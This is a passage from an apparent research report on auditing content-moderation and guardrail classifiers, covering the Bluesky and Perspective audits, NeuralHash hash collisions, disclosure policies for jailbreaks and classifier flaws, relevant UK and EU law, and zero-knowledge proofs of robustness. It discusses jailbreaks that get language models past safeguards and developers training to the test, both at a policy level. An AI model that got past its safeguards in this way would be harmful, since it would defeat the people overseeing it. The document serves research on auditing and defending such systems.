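The two audits measured different things. Achara and Chhabra used demographic parity as one of their measures, which compares the share of comments that a classifier flags for each group. If comments about one group contain more abuse, even a classifier that makes no mistakes will show a gap, but a classifier that flags almost everything will look fair. Google's service flagged a larger share of comments than the others, which may explain its good result. The researchers' own example of a fair classifier labelled comments at random. Swapping words in the same sentence is a better test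 of bias, although it can't reveal whether a classifier misses implicit hate that names no group.

### What public records add

These audits used collections of test sentences, so they don't show how much harmful content gets through on a real platform. An outsider who sees only what a platform removes can check whether the removals were justified. To find out what the platform missed, the outsider also needs a random sample of everything users posted.

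Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, makes both available by publishing one stream of users' posts and another of the labels its moderation service applies. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected 10.6 million labels from 2025. They checked 1,000 labelled posts by hand and agreed that 83.7% were harmful, which is the service's precision. They also checked 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, a recall of 22.2%.

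The precision figure depends on how the researchers drew their sample. They took about 111 posts from each of nine categories, but about 70% of Bluesky's labels are for pornography, and the researchers agreed with every pornography label they checked. If the categories were weighted by how often Bluesky uses them, precision would be about 95%. Precision was 67% for "intolerant", the label closest to hate speech, and 51% for "rude". Most posts with these two labels are replies, and the annotators saw them without the rest of the conversation, so some of the apparent errors may be the annotators' own.

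The recall figure comes from only 27 posts, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 42%. All six posts that Bluesky caught had labels of the kind it applies automatically, usually within seconds. It had caught none of the 17 harmful posts in categories that moderators label by hand. Even allowing for the small sample, Bluesky probably misses at least four in five posts of this kind. Moderators mostly see posts that users report, and the typical "rude" label arrived more than eight days after the post.

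Bluesky also published the program that turns an image classifier's scores into labels, which let Singh and colleagues investigate why some harmful images get no label. They examined 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones, and found 36 harmful posts that neither Bluesky nor the published program had flagged. In 22 of these, the classifier gave a relevant score of at least 0.55, but below the threshold for a label. In the other 14, the only high scores were in categories the program had no rule for. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 22 but cause more false alarms. Catching the other 14 would require new rules.

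The published program only approximates the live service. It flagged 47 of the 336 posts that Bluesky had left unlabelled, and Bluesky may have changed its rules since releasing the code in April 2024. People trying to evade detection can read the same code, but without it an auditor would know only that some harmful images got through.

### The NeuralHash episode

Outsiders published the workings of NeuralHash, Apple's system for matching photographs. On August 5, 2021, Apple announced that before uploading users' photographs to iCloud, its devices would compare them with a list of known child abuse images. Privacy groups and security researchers objected at once, and thousands of people signed an open letter within days. They worried mainly that governments could force Apple to search for other material, a danger even if the matching never made a mistake.

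About two weeks later, a developer who had found NeuralHash in Apple's existing software published instructions for extracting it. Others soon produced two different pictures with the same code. Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted version was generic, not final, and that a second, secret matching program on its servers would check the results before anyone reported a user. Outsiders had neither the final version nor the second program, so the matching codes showed a flaw in one component but didn't establish that the complete system would accuse innocent people.

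Apple postponed the plan on September 3, 2021, citing feedback from customers, advocacy groups, researchers and others, and said in December 2022 that it had dropped the plan. The opposition began before anyone had published the program, so the collisions can't have started it. They gave critics a concrete example and may have added to the pressure, but nobody outside Apple can say how much they mattered.

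Publication had a clearer effect on research. Because anyone could now run NeuralHash, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel could search for the accidental matches between faces. Apple withdrew the plan, so the episode doesn't show whether publication leads operators to repair a system they keep using.

### Have operators repaired what others published?

The most promising case is a flaw in Jigsaw's Perspective, which in an early evaluation scored "I am a gay man" as toxic merely because the sentence named an identity. According to Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, Jigsaw disclosed the flaw and then ran a public competition on the problem, which is rare among commercial providers.

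Later tests suggest that Perspective improved. In HateCheck, it passed 84% of neutral statements about groups, compared with 21% and 59% for two BERT classifiers. In the 2024 audit, neutral statements that named a group made up 6% of the Perspective false alarms that the researchers examined, compared with 15% to 27% for the other services. But both tests compared Perspective with other classifiers, not with an earlier version of itself. The repair may also have been narrow, because Perspective still flagged 46% of HateCheck's positive statements about groups, such as "I love immigrants".

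Counter-speech seems to have been a more persistent problem. HateCheck documented the problem in 2020, and in 2024 Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues still found counter-speech among the false alarms of all five services. They were surprised that developers had apparently done nothing about biases already well known from earlier research. But the two studies used different texts, so Perspective may have improved at recognising counter-speech without solving the problem.

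Operators retrain their classifiers, sometimes with large effects. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, report that Jigsaw frequently retrained Perspective to correct weaknesses and biases. They used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings for testing language models. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, which reduced the number labelled toxic by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models on a widely used benchmark.

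This proves that the classifier changed, but not that it improved. The new version may have corrected thousands of false alarms or started to miss thousands of toxic prompts. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues point out that Jigsaw kept no public record of changes and didn't let users keep using an older version. An outsider therefore couldn't connect a published flaw with a particular update.

None of the three recent audits includes a retest after publication. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues repeated their first two experiments after about three months and got consistent results, but they did this before the paper came out. Achara and Chhabra suggest using their reworded comments to compare later versions of the same services, which would make a retest fairly easy. Until someone does this, we can't tell from these audits whether the flaws are ever repaired, or how many days pass between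 publication and repair, which is T in the earlier formula for extra evasions.

Experiments show that retraining on failures can work. In *Learning from the Worst* (2021), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked trained annotators to write posts that a hate speech classifier would get wrong, then retrained the classifier on the results. Four rounds of this produced about 40,000 posts. Later versions of the classifier were harder to fool and did better on HateCheck.

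Peng, Michael and colleagues tested a faster repair for guardrail classifiers in *Rapid Response* (2024). They took one example of each attack strategy, had a language model generate similar ones, and trained the classifier on them. The best method cut the success rate of attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of unfamiliar variants by a factor of more than 15. Both studies measure what a developer could achieve with a reported failure, but not how long companies take to do it.

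### Training to the test

A developer can also use published tests to improve a score without improving the classifier. Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022) studied this in *Checking HateCheck* by training BERT on part of HateCheck and measuring what it had learned. In most versions of the experiment, they first trained the model on one of two collections of tweets.

Researchers withheld different parts of the HateCheck test suite from training in turn. When they withheld all the cases about one group, such as Muslims or disabled people, training on the rest still improved accuracy on the withheld cases. When they withheld one of the 29 tests, accuracy on it also improved, but by less. HateCheck sorts its tests into 11 classes, such as negation or threats, and when they withheld a whole class, accuracy on it fell slightly, though the drop could be due to chance. Training therefore helped with the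 types of failure the model had seen and with closely related ones.

The classifier's performance on ordinary tweets fell significantly after the extra training. One model gave a tweet with a homophobic insult a 98% probability of being hateful before the training and 0.2% afterwards. A company that repaired its classifier this way could announce a much better HateCheck score while its users saw more hateful posts.

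The experiment probably makes the problem look worse than it has to be. The model was trained on the tweets first and the test cases afterwards, so it could forget what it had learned from the tweets. A careful developer would mix the two, or at least check performance on ordinary posts before releasing the new version. *Learning from the Worst* also reports more encouraging results, perhaps because its annotators kept writing new posts instead of reusing a fixed set.

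An auditor can guard against training to the test by keeping some of the cases secret. Suppose a classifier's accuracy on published cases rises from 20% to 90% after an update, while its accuracy on secret cases rises from 20% to 40%. Most of the improvement is then specific to the published cases.

The results of Luz de Araujo and Roth suggest that the auditor should keep whole classes of failure secret rather than a random selection of cases. Röttger and colleagues generated about nine tenths of their cases from 460 templates, so two cases may differ only in the group they name. A random selection would therefore be too similar to the published cases to reveal the problem. If whole classes were kept secret, the developer would know less about what to repair, so the auditor might share those cases with the developer privately after the retest.

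### After Perspective

Much of this research will soon be impossible to repeat because Perspective closes at the end of 2026. Jigsaw has accepted no new access requests since February, so research teams without access can't repeat the audits even now.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues found 223 papers that tested or used Perspective. In 83 of them, researchers evaluated it as a classifier. In the other 140, they used it to measure online discussions, filter training data or evaluate language models, so its errors may have affected their results.

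To preserve some of this work, they have published Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 data sets. Others can use the archive to check results on those texts or compare a new classifier with Perspective. They can't use it to score new texts, so they can't test the effect of rewording comments or swapping the names of groups. The archive also omits the texts for legal and ethical reasons, and some of the original posts may no longer be available.

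Switching to another company's service could lead to the same problem. OpenAI's moderation service is free, as Perspective was, and OpenAI can replace the model behind it without changing the name researchers use to access it. A classifier that researchers can download is safer in this respect, because they can keep the exact version they tested.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues add that Perspective's flaws are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published more than its competitors. The amount of criticism is therefore poor evidence that Perspective was worse than services that outsiders can't inspect. A company that noticed only the criticism might decide to publish less.

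They ask Jigsaw to release its models, including the different versions, and the instructions it gave annotators. Researchers could then run HateCheck on each version. If the versions were dated, the results would show which published flaws Jigsaw repaired, how long each repair took, and whether it made the classifier worse at anything else.

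## Who should be told about a flaw, and when?

Publishing a flaw does the least harm after the developer has repaired it, so software security researchers usually tell the developer first and everyone else later, a practice called coordinated disclosure. This works well when one patch can remove the flaw, which is rarely possible with classifiers. The people who test classifiers are still working out their own rules for disclosure.

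### The procedure for software

The researcher first reports the flaw privately. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit* recommends that organisations set up a dedicated email address or web form so that the report reaches someone who can help fix the problem. The developer confirms the flaw, then writes and distributes a patch, and the researcher publishes afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave explain in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (2026) that researchers traditionally agreed to wait a few months before publishing and could privately warn other affected parties in the meantime.

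If a flaw affects many companies, a coordinator can deal with all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988. It accepts the report, contacts the affected vendors, arranges a period of secrecy and publishes an advisory once the fixes are in place.

The time limit is essential because, if researchers always waited for a patch, a developer could keep a flaw secret forever by never writing one.

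### Why classifiers fit it badly

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, attributes the difficulty to how these programs are made. Data, rather than a programmer's logic, shapes a machine-learning model, so its flaws are often hard to identify precisely but can be easy to exploit. A report that a filter misses a certain post describes a symptom rather than the underlying flaw. The developer can add the post to the training data, but similar posts may still get through, and later training may bring the failure back. Extra training can also cause new failures, as in the HateCheck experiment where a classifier stopped recognising a homophobic insult.

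The two sides therefore need to agree on what counts as a repair. For example, the developer might have to show that the new version catches 95% of similar posts it has never seen, flags no more harmless posts than before, and passes the same test after every later update.

Google doubts that disclosure programmes are the right solution for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model past its safeguards. It argues that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. Both claims are plausible, since the *Rapid Response* experiments found that retraining worked far better on familiar kinds of attack than on new variants. A developer can often do something useful within weeks, even if the underlying weakness remains.

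One flaw may affect several companies' classifiers, since developers use similar training data and methods. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends coordination centres that would send each flaw report to every organisation subscribed to a relevant tag, such as a model's name.

Suppose five companies have the same flaw and need 5, 10, 20, 40 and 90 days to repair it. If a researcher tells only the fastest company and publishes on day 5, the other four learn of the flaw that day and remain exposed for 10, 20, 40 and 90 days, or 160 days in total. If the researcher tells all five at the start and publishes on day 60, only the slowest is exposed, for 30 days. Waiting for every repair would avoid those 30 days too, but then one company that did nothing could prevent publication.

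### What waiting costs

Secrecy has a cost too, because some evaders already know about the flaw and continue to use it. The earlier formula for extra evasions used an example with 200 people who would exploit a published flaw twice a day, 25% of whom would have had it anyway. Suppose those 50 people have it from the start:

| What the researcher does | Days until repair | People using the flaw | Evasions before repair |
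|---|---|---|---|
| Reports privately, and the developer is quick | 14 | 50 | 1,400 |
| Publishes at once, and the developer is quick | 14 | 200 | 5,600 |
| Reports privately, and the developer is slow | 60 | 50 | 6,000 |

A private report is by far the best option if the developer acts on it. If only publicity would make the developer hurry, immediate publication is slightly better than a slow private repair. In this model, publishing at once reduces evasions only if it makes the repair more than four times faster, given that 25% already knew about the flaw. The threshold is 1 divided by that share, so it would rise to 20 times if only 5% already knew.

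A deadline is meant to produce the result in the top row, since a developer who knows that publication is coming has a reason to act. It is uncertain whether deadlines work for classifiers, because the audits of commercial services didn't measure repair times.

### The policies, clause by clause

The *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, took its current form in August 2026. Transluce treats a reproducible flaw as a security vulnerability if people widely agree that it is undesirable, malicious users could soon do concrete harm with it, and a specific technical fix is feasible. These vulnerabilities include a few severe weaknesses in safeguards, such as jailbreaks that work for almost any request. Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability before it tells the public. If the system is publicly available, Transluce generally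 publishes within 60 days, unless both sides agree to an extension and the developer is making an honest effort.

Transluce classes most other problems, such as hate speech, as behavioural flaws, and decides case by case whether to give the developer advance notice. It considers whether a fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether the public is safer knowing, since people might use the information to choose a safer product.

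Transluce promises advance notice only for flaws that have a feasible fix, although evaders could use a flaw that nobody knows how to repair for longest after publication. Transluce reasons that a developer who can't act gains little from a warning. As an exception, it can withhold information that would foreseeably do more harm than good, especially when nobody can patch the system.

Transluce wrote its policy to meet requirement 5.4 of AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum for independent evaluations. Under this requirement, evaluators must publish and follow a policy for disclosing the vulnerabilities they find.

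*Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector for image generators that someone has specialised to produce child sexual abuse material. The researchers ask anyone who finds a weakness in the detector to report it to them privately, with a working demonstration and any plans for publication. They promise to help write a patch, and they encourage publication once all current users have it. This rule protects every user but sets no deadline, so one organisation that is slow to update could delay publication indefinitely.

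Developers' own terms can be much stricter. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks that produce information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, participants must sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's terms forbid them to reveal vulnerabilities, "even resolved ones", outside the programme without the company's express consent. OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, outputs, findings and communications.

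| Policy | Who hears first | When the finder may publish | Can other affected developers be told? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transluce, security vulnerabilities | The developer | Usually within 60 days | Yes, if the flaw may transfer |
| Transluce, behavioural flaws | Case by case | Case by case | No specific rule |
| Suriyakumar and colleagues | The detector's creators | After all current users have the patch | No specific rule |
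| OpenAI's weapons bounty | OpenAI | The agreement covers all findings | Unclear |
| Anthropic's weapons bounty | Anthropic | Only with Anthropic's consent | Unclear |
| Anthropic's cyber jailbreak programme | Anthropic | After coordinating the date | Yes |

Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that assist cyberattacks is far more open. It pays nothing, but anyone can take part without signing an agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference, because Anthropic set up the programme after the US government reportedly suspended access to one of its models over its cyber capabilities. Both have a stake, since they have reported jailbreaks to developers and Gleave runs an organisation that tests models. But the terms they quote are clearly restrictive. Secrecy protects users until a flaw is fixed, and after that it mostly protects the company.

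### Few places to report hateful content

None of these bounties is meant for someone who finds that a filter misses hate speech. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies and found that 96 had no channel for reports and only 48 mentioned AI vulnerabilities. Adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong, were in scope 80% of the time, but harmful output only 45% and jailbreaks 27%. These are probably percentages of the companies that took a position, since too few mentioned AI for them to be percentages of all 264.

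A company may accept or reject a report depending on how it is worded. A tester could describe the same failure as an adversarial example, which sounds like a security problem, or as harmful output, which sounds like a complaint about content. Piao and colleagues also compared companies' policies with a public database of AI incidents. Companies mostly addressed technical vulnerabilities, while most incidents concerned content safety.

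*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws, run by developers, government agencies and other organisations. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 questions, and only two asked whether the finder had published the flaw or was about to. Recipients need this information to decide which reports are urgent. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors.

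Longpre and colleagues count Anthropic and OpenAI among the nine systems that allow public disclosure. This seems to contradict Barton-Cooper and Gleave, probably because the companies run several programmes with different rules. For Anthropic, Longpre and colleagues looked at the general programme for security vulnerabilities, not the bounty for jailbreaks.

Their own system, also called FLARE-AI, produces one report that the finder can send to several developers and coordinators. It accepts every kind of flaw, so it would accept a report about a hate-speech filter. CMU explains that CERT/CC can review reports it receives this way and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. The system was still a demonstration when Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre announced it in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (2026), and only a few organisations had agreed to receive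 its reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting flaws in one place could attract attackers, and they reduce this risk by not storing reports centrally.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the NCSC considered the same problem in a joint post, AISI's *From bugs to bypasses*. According to *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards* (Parsons, 2026), they count separate classifiers among a model's safeguards, so their advice covers guardrail classifiers. They advise developers to define the scope clearly, deal with known weaknesses before inviting reports, and make reports easy to track and reproduce, as summarised in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They also warn that sorting reports can take a lot of work and that a disclosure programme doesn't by itself make a model safer.

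It is hard to judge how severe a weakness is without knowing where a system will run. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) considers image matching through client-side scanning, which users might be able to switch off on their own devices. This is a serious weakness when offenders exchange pictures with each other. It matters much less when an offender contacts a child, because the child is very unlikely to have disabled the check. The same flaw could therefore justify an urgent private warning in one product and ordinary publication in another.

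### What the law makes public

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, different audiences get different amounts of information. Article 15 requires all but small online services to publish a report on content moderation at least once a year. If they use automated tools, the report must include indicators of the tools' accuracy and possible rate of error, but the article doesn't specify which indicators. Precision and recall for each type of content would be much more useful than overall accuracy, and would give evaders little help.

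Article 40 lets regulators ask the largest platforms and search engines to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their algorithms. Researchers vetted by a national regulator can also request data from these companies to study systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content, and the measures meant to reduce those risks. These researchers must be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure, and commit to publishing their results free of charge.

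A platform has 15 days to object that access would create significant vulnerabilities in the security of its service or expose confidential information. If it objects, it must propose another way to provide suitable data, and the regulator decides. For a classifier, the platform might offer to let researchers run queries on its own computers instead of giving them a copy.

Article 42 requires the same companies to publish their risk assessments and their independent auditors' reports. The companies may remove information if publishing it would cause significant security vulnerabilities, undermine public security, harm users or reveal confidential information. But they must send regulators the complete reports and their reasons for each removal. This keeps the removed passages from people trying to evade a classifier and lets regulators check whether publishing them would have been dangerous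 or just embarrassing.

These articles regulate what companies publish and whom they give access to. They don't cover whether an outsider who finds a flaw by testing a public service should warn the company first, so the outsider has to rely on policies like Transluce's.

In the UK, the Online Safety Act 2023 allows Ofcom, the communications regulator, to require a service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child sexual abuse material. Accredited technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, which the government approves and publishes on Ofcom's advice. Because these standards are public, outsiders know what level of performance to expect. However, a system that is accurate on ordinary pictures may still miss altered ones, so a standard needs a separate test for evasion to cover robustness.

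Section 248 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows ministers to extend these powers to services that generate content with AI. The government must report to Parliament on its progress by December 31, 2026, unless it presents draft regulations first.

### Material that testers may not possess

A researcher who finds that a filter misses a hateful post can attach the post to a report, but possessing child sexual abuse material or sending it to the developer may itself be a crime, whatever the researcher's intentions. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found guidance on this in only one. People using FLARE-AI indicate at the start whether a report involves such material. If it does, FLARE-AI directs them to the appropriate authorities and doesn't accept the report.

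The law also restricts testing. Suriyakumar and colleagues note that in the United States it is illegal even to attempt to generate child sexual abuse material, so nobody can legally test a model by asking for it. They study add-ons, small files that specialise an image generator and that users upload to public websites. Their detector feeds random noise into the generator with the add-on installed, records the activity inside the network and stops before an image is produced. A simple classifier then uses these records to predict what the add-on was made for.

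Authorised organisations held the illegal add-ons throughout the research. The detector recognised all 126 of them, across three image generators. Only 18 were for one of the generators, so even if those were a random sample, the true detection rate for that generator could plausibly be as low as about 81%. The false alarm rate for ordinary add-ons was below 1% on two of the generators and about 4% on the third.

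False alarms are unusually hard to resolve here because the website couldn't lawfully generate pictures to find out which alarms were mistakes. A false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 1,000 of these mistakes for every 100,000 harmless uploads. The researchers withheld details of where the illegal add-ons came from and how the team gained access to them. That is a sensible precaution, but outsiders can't easily repeat the test as a result.

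The UK has started to create a legal route for such work. While the law was still before Parliament, the campaign group CARE explained in *Government to allow testing of AI systems to prevent child sexual abuse* (2025) that developers couldn't test whether their systems would produce abuse images without risking criminal liability. An amendment would let "authorised testers" from technology companies and child protection charities run these tests.

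According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the act makes it a crime to possess, adapt or supply an AI model made to generate child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The act's Technology Testing Defence allows the Secretary of State to permit relevant organisations to possess such models for an appropriate purpose, such as testing what they can do.

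The act became law on April 29, 2026, but only certain provisions came into force on June 29, according to the law firm DWF's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026). The defence also requires permission from the Secretary of State, so the act's passage alone didn't authorise anyone to begin testing. The government's May factsheet names no permitted organisation. An organisation that wants to test would have to check both that the defence is in force and that the permission covers its work.

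The factsheet discusses the defence only in connection with image generators. An outsider who wants to test an image-matching system needs either the illegal pictures or the help of an organisation that holds them lawfully. Until the law is clear, the safest arrangement is for the outsider to supply the test program and for the organisation to run it and return only the numbers. The outsider can then report a failure rate to the developer without possessing any of the pictures.

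### A failed certificate for a hate-speech filter

Hate speech is easier to handle because an auditor can usually possess the test posts, at least where the law allows it. In an invented example, an independent auditor tests a large platform's filter on 500 posts that nearly all annotators consider hateful. For each post, the region R contains every version made by replacing up to two words with listed synonyms. The verifier certifies 300 posts, returns "unknown" for 140 and finds counterexamples for 60.

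The auditor's first task is to have people read the 60 counterexamples. Suppose they judge that 45 are still hateful and that the changes made the other 15 harmless. Those 15 result from mistakes in the list of synonyms, not in the filter. The share of posts that withstand every change that preserves their meaning is therefore between 60% and 91%, and it would be wrong to report that 40% failed.

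As in the study of guardrail classifiers, the texts are far more sensitive than the formal answers. A reasonable division would be:

| Recipient | At once | After the repair, or on day 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30 of the 45 texts, the region R, the threshold and the version tested | The other 15 texts, after a retest |
| Regulator | The counts and the date by which the developer should respond | The complete report, including the retest |
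| Accredited researchers | The definition of R and the counts | All 45 texts, under a duty of confidentiality |
| Public | The definition of R, the share certified and the false-positive rate | Failure rates by type of hate, the time taken to repair, and examples the filter now catches |

Under Transluce's policy this would probably be a behavioural flaw, so the auditor wouldn't have to warn the developer first. A warning is still clearly worthwhile, because the developer can retrain the filter within weeks, and anyone who read the texts could use them immediately to get past it. If the auditor finds that some of the texts also get past another company's filter, the auditor should send them to that company on the same day.

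Holding back 15 texts guards against the developer training the classifier just to pass the test, and Transluce reserves the right to withhold some examples for the same reason. As with other secret test cases, the 15 should cover whole types of failure. The retest should happen well before day 60, so that the developer has time to work on those failures.

Suppose the new version catches all 30 texts that the developer received but only six of the 15 that the auditor held back. The developer has fixed the examples it was given but not the underlying weakness. The auditor should then hand over the remaining texts and could agree to a short extension if the developer is making a real effort. On day 60 the public can still learn how many of the 45 texts the filter catches, without seeing the nine that get through.

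Accredited researchers need the texts to check whether the annotators were right about the 45 and whether the list of synonyms was reasonable, which the regulator may not have the staff to do. If they request the material under Article 40 and the platform objects on security grounds, it could offer to let them examine the texts and query the old version of the filter on its own computers.

The timetable would have to change if other companies had downloaded the filter, since some would still be running the old version on day 60. The auditor could publish the counts and urge those companies to update, but the public report should omit any text that still gets past the old version.

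## Can robustness be proved without revealing the classifier?

When an auditor reports that a verifier certified 300 of 500 hateful posts, the public has to trust that figure, because nobody can repeat the calculation without the filter's weights. If the developer published the weights, evaders could test the filter privately as often as they liked. For some properties, the developer can instead publish a cryptographic proof that anyone can check but that reveals neither the weights nor the posts the filter misses.

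### Proof without disclosure

In a zero-knowledge proof, one party convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ann tells a colour-blind friend that two balls, which look the same to him, have different colours. He puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and Ann says whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she would have to guess, and she would get all 20 of 20 answers right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers the friend is convinced, but he still doesn't know what colour either ball is.

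In modern systems, a fixed rule generates the challenges from the developer's own data in a way the developer can't manipulate. The proof is then a file that anyone can check later without exchanging messages with the developer.

The developer also needs a commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. It is a short code computed from the weights. Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, describe its two properties: it reveals nothing about the weights, and the developer can't later find different weights that fit it. Proving that a classifier is robust then takes four steps:

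1. Commit to the weights before the classifier goes into service.
2. Compute the certificate in private, with an ordinary verifier.
3. Prove that this calculation is correct for the committed weights.
4. Show that the classifier in service has the same weights.

### A worked example on the last layer

The one-corner check is a good candidate because it needs only a sum and a comparison. The box and the threshold τ are public, while the weights w and the bias b are secret. The one difficulty is that the worst corner depends on the sign of each weight, which is also secret. The developer can get around this by writing each weight as a difference, p_i − n_i, committing to both parts, and proving four things:

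- every p_i and n_i is zero or more
- p_i − n_i = w_i
- m = Σ (p_i l_i − n_i u_i) + b
- m > ln(τ / (1 − τ)).

In the earlier example, the weights were 2 and −1, the bias was −0.5, and the box ran from 0.5 to 1.5 and from −1 to 0.5. The developer writes the weights as 2 − 0 and 0 − 1, which gives m = 2 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. This is above −0.08, the total that corresponds to τ = 0.48, so the proof succeeds. A dishonest developer can't benefit from a different split, because every split into non-negative parts gives a valid lower limit, and using larger parts than necessary only reduces that limit. For example, writing the first weight as 3 − 1 gives m = −1, and the proof fails.

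The public learns that m is high enough, but not its exact value or anything else about the weights. *FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) suggests checking only the final layers of models too large for its method, but leaves this to future work.

For a guardrail classifier, a proof about only the last layer would establish little. The box describes vectors inside a hidden network, so a developer could choose a box that no harmful prompt ever reaches. To rule this out, the developer would have to prove that named harmful prompts produce vectors in the box, and that proof has to cover the whole transformer. A developer could also commit to a last layer with weights of 0 and a bias of 1, which gives every input a score of 0.73 and passes the check for any box. Nobody could see that this classifier flags everything, so the developer also needs to prove a false-positive rate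 for the same commitment.

### What existing systems can prove

South, Camuto and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs*, built a system that could prove such a rate. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that is quick to check. The developer runs the committed model on a public test set and proves that each output came from that model. An optional step hides the individual outputs and reveals only the final score, such as the accuracy.

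This proves ordinary test results, not robustness. Ordinary results are enough for erase-and-check, however, because its certified accuracy depends only on how many unaltered harmful prompts the base filter flags. A developer could prove that number, and the robustness guarantee would then follow from the theorem, as long as the service actually runs erase-and-check.

The main obstacle is the time and storage needed to produce proofs. A small network that recognizes handwritten digits needed 0.3 seconds per proof, but a language model with 250,000 parameters needed 2,781 seconds (46 minutes) and a 219-gigabyte file of data for producing proofs. Checking the language model's proof took less than three seconds. At 46 minutes per proof, a test of 500 posts would take 16 days on one machine. If the time grew in proportion to the number of parameters, a guardrail with eight billion would need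 nearly three years per prompt. Faster systems have appeared since, but a very large speedup was needed.

Yadav and colleagues prove something closer to robustness. They prove to a loan applicant that the decision would be the same for someone of a different gender, even if the other details also changed slightly. They fix the sensitive feature at each possible value in turn, find how far the other details can move before the decision changes, and report the smallest distance. Their networks had two hidden layers with at most ten units in total, and a proof took 1.17 minutes on average on a German credit data set. The proof leaks a little information because it reveals how many boundaries the search crossed inside the network.

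Zhong and colleagues handled a network with 2.9 million parameters using a system called PANDA. It uses CROWN, a form of bound propagation that encloses each nonlinear function in the network between two straight lines. The developer looks for good lines outside the proof, then proves only that they are valid. For example, if the input to a ReLU lies between −1 and 3, a line that rises from 0 to 3 over this range is a valid upper bound. The proof only has to check the two ends, because the ReLU's graph bends upwards and so cannot rise above the line between them. For S-shaped functions such as the sigmoid, checking four points is enough.

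| System | What one proof covers | Size of network | Time to produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Fairness of one decision | At most 10 hidden units | 70 seconds (German credit data) |
| South and colleagues | One output of a language model | 250,000 parameters | 2,781 seconds |
| Zhong and colleagues | Robustness around one sentence | About 4,000 parameters | 20–23 seconds |
| Zhong and colleagues | Robustness around one image | 2.9 million parameters | 226–334 seconds |

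The sentences come from the verification competition's text benchmark. The proof doesn't cover the separate model that turns each sentence into the classifier's 30 input numbers, so the embedding gap remains.

PANDA's timings come from versions of the component proofs that don't hide the private data. Zhong and colleagues estimate that the hiding versions would be slower by only a small constant factor, but they haven't measured it. The proofs also use whole numbers, so the system has to round the weights and everything it computes from them. PANDA reproduced every certificate that ordinary CROWN had issued in the tests, but the tests included only inputs that CROWN had already certified, so they couldn't show whether rounding ever produces a certificate that CROWN wouldn't have issued. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that rounding is harmless, and say that a concurrent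 system, Azkaban, accounts for it but has slower and larger proofs.

A proof can cover a larger network if the claim is weaker. In *FairZK*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) proved the fairness of a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. Their method uses overall measures of the network, such as the most a layer can stretch a vector, and Zhong and colleagues say this approach gives weaker bounds.

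### Is it the same model?

A proof about one classifier is no use if the platform runs another. Under South and colleagues' scheme, a user can challenge any answer, and the developer must then prove that the model it committed to gives that answer for that input. The developer can return the answer immediately and supply the proof later, so the service doesn't slow down.

Random challenges limit the computation needed. If 5% of a service's answers differ from those of the committed model, 100 random challenges will expose at least one 99.4% of the time. If only 1% differ, the chance is 63%. A substitute model passes any challenge where it gives the same answer as the committed model.

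This would work less well on a social network, where users see only that a post has disappeared and a human moderator may have removed it. To fix this, the platform would have to return the classifier's own verdict. But a new commitment for every update would create a dated public record of versions, which researchers who used Perspective never had.

### Secret lists of illegal images

In image matching, the most important secret is often the list of images to match against. Scheffler and Mayer (2023) explain in *SoK: Content Moderation for End-to-End Encryption* that organisations keep lists of child abuse images secret to protect investigative methods and prevent evasion. But users then can't readily check that the system detects only what its operator claims, which worried critics of Apple's plan.

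Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023), in *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, address this problem for systems in which users never see the list and the operator never sees pictures that don't match. They designed protocols for three kinds of public verification:

- certification that outside groups approve the list
- proof that a particular lawful picture is not on it
- eventual notice to users whose pictures matched by mistake.

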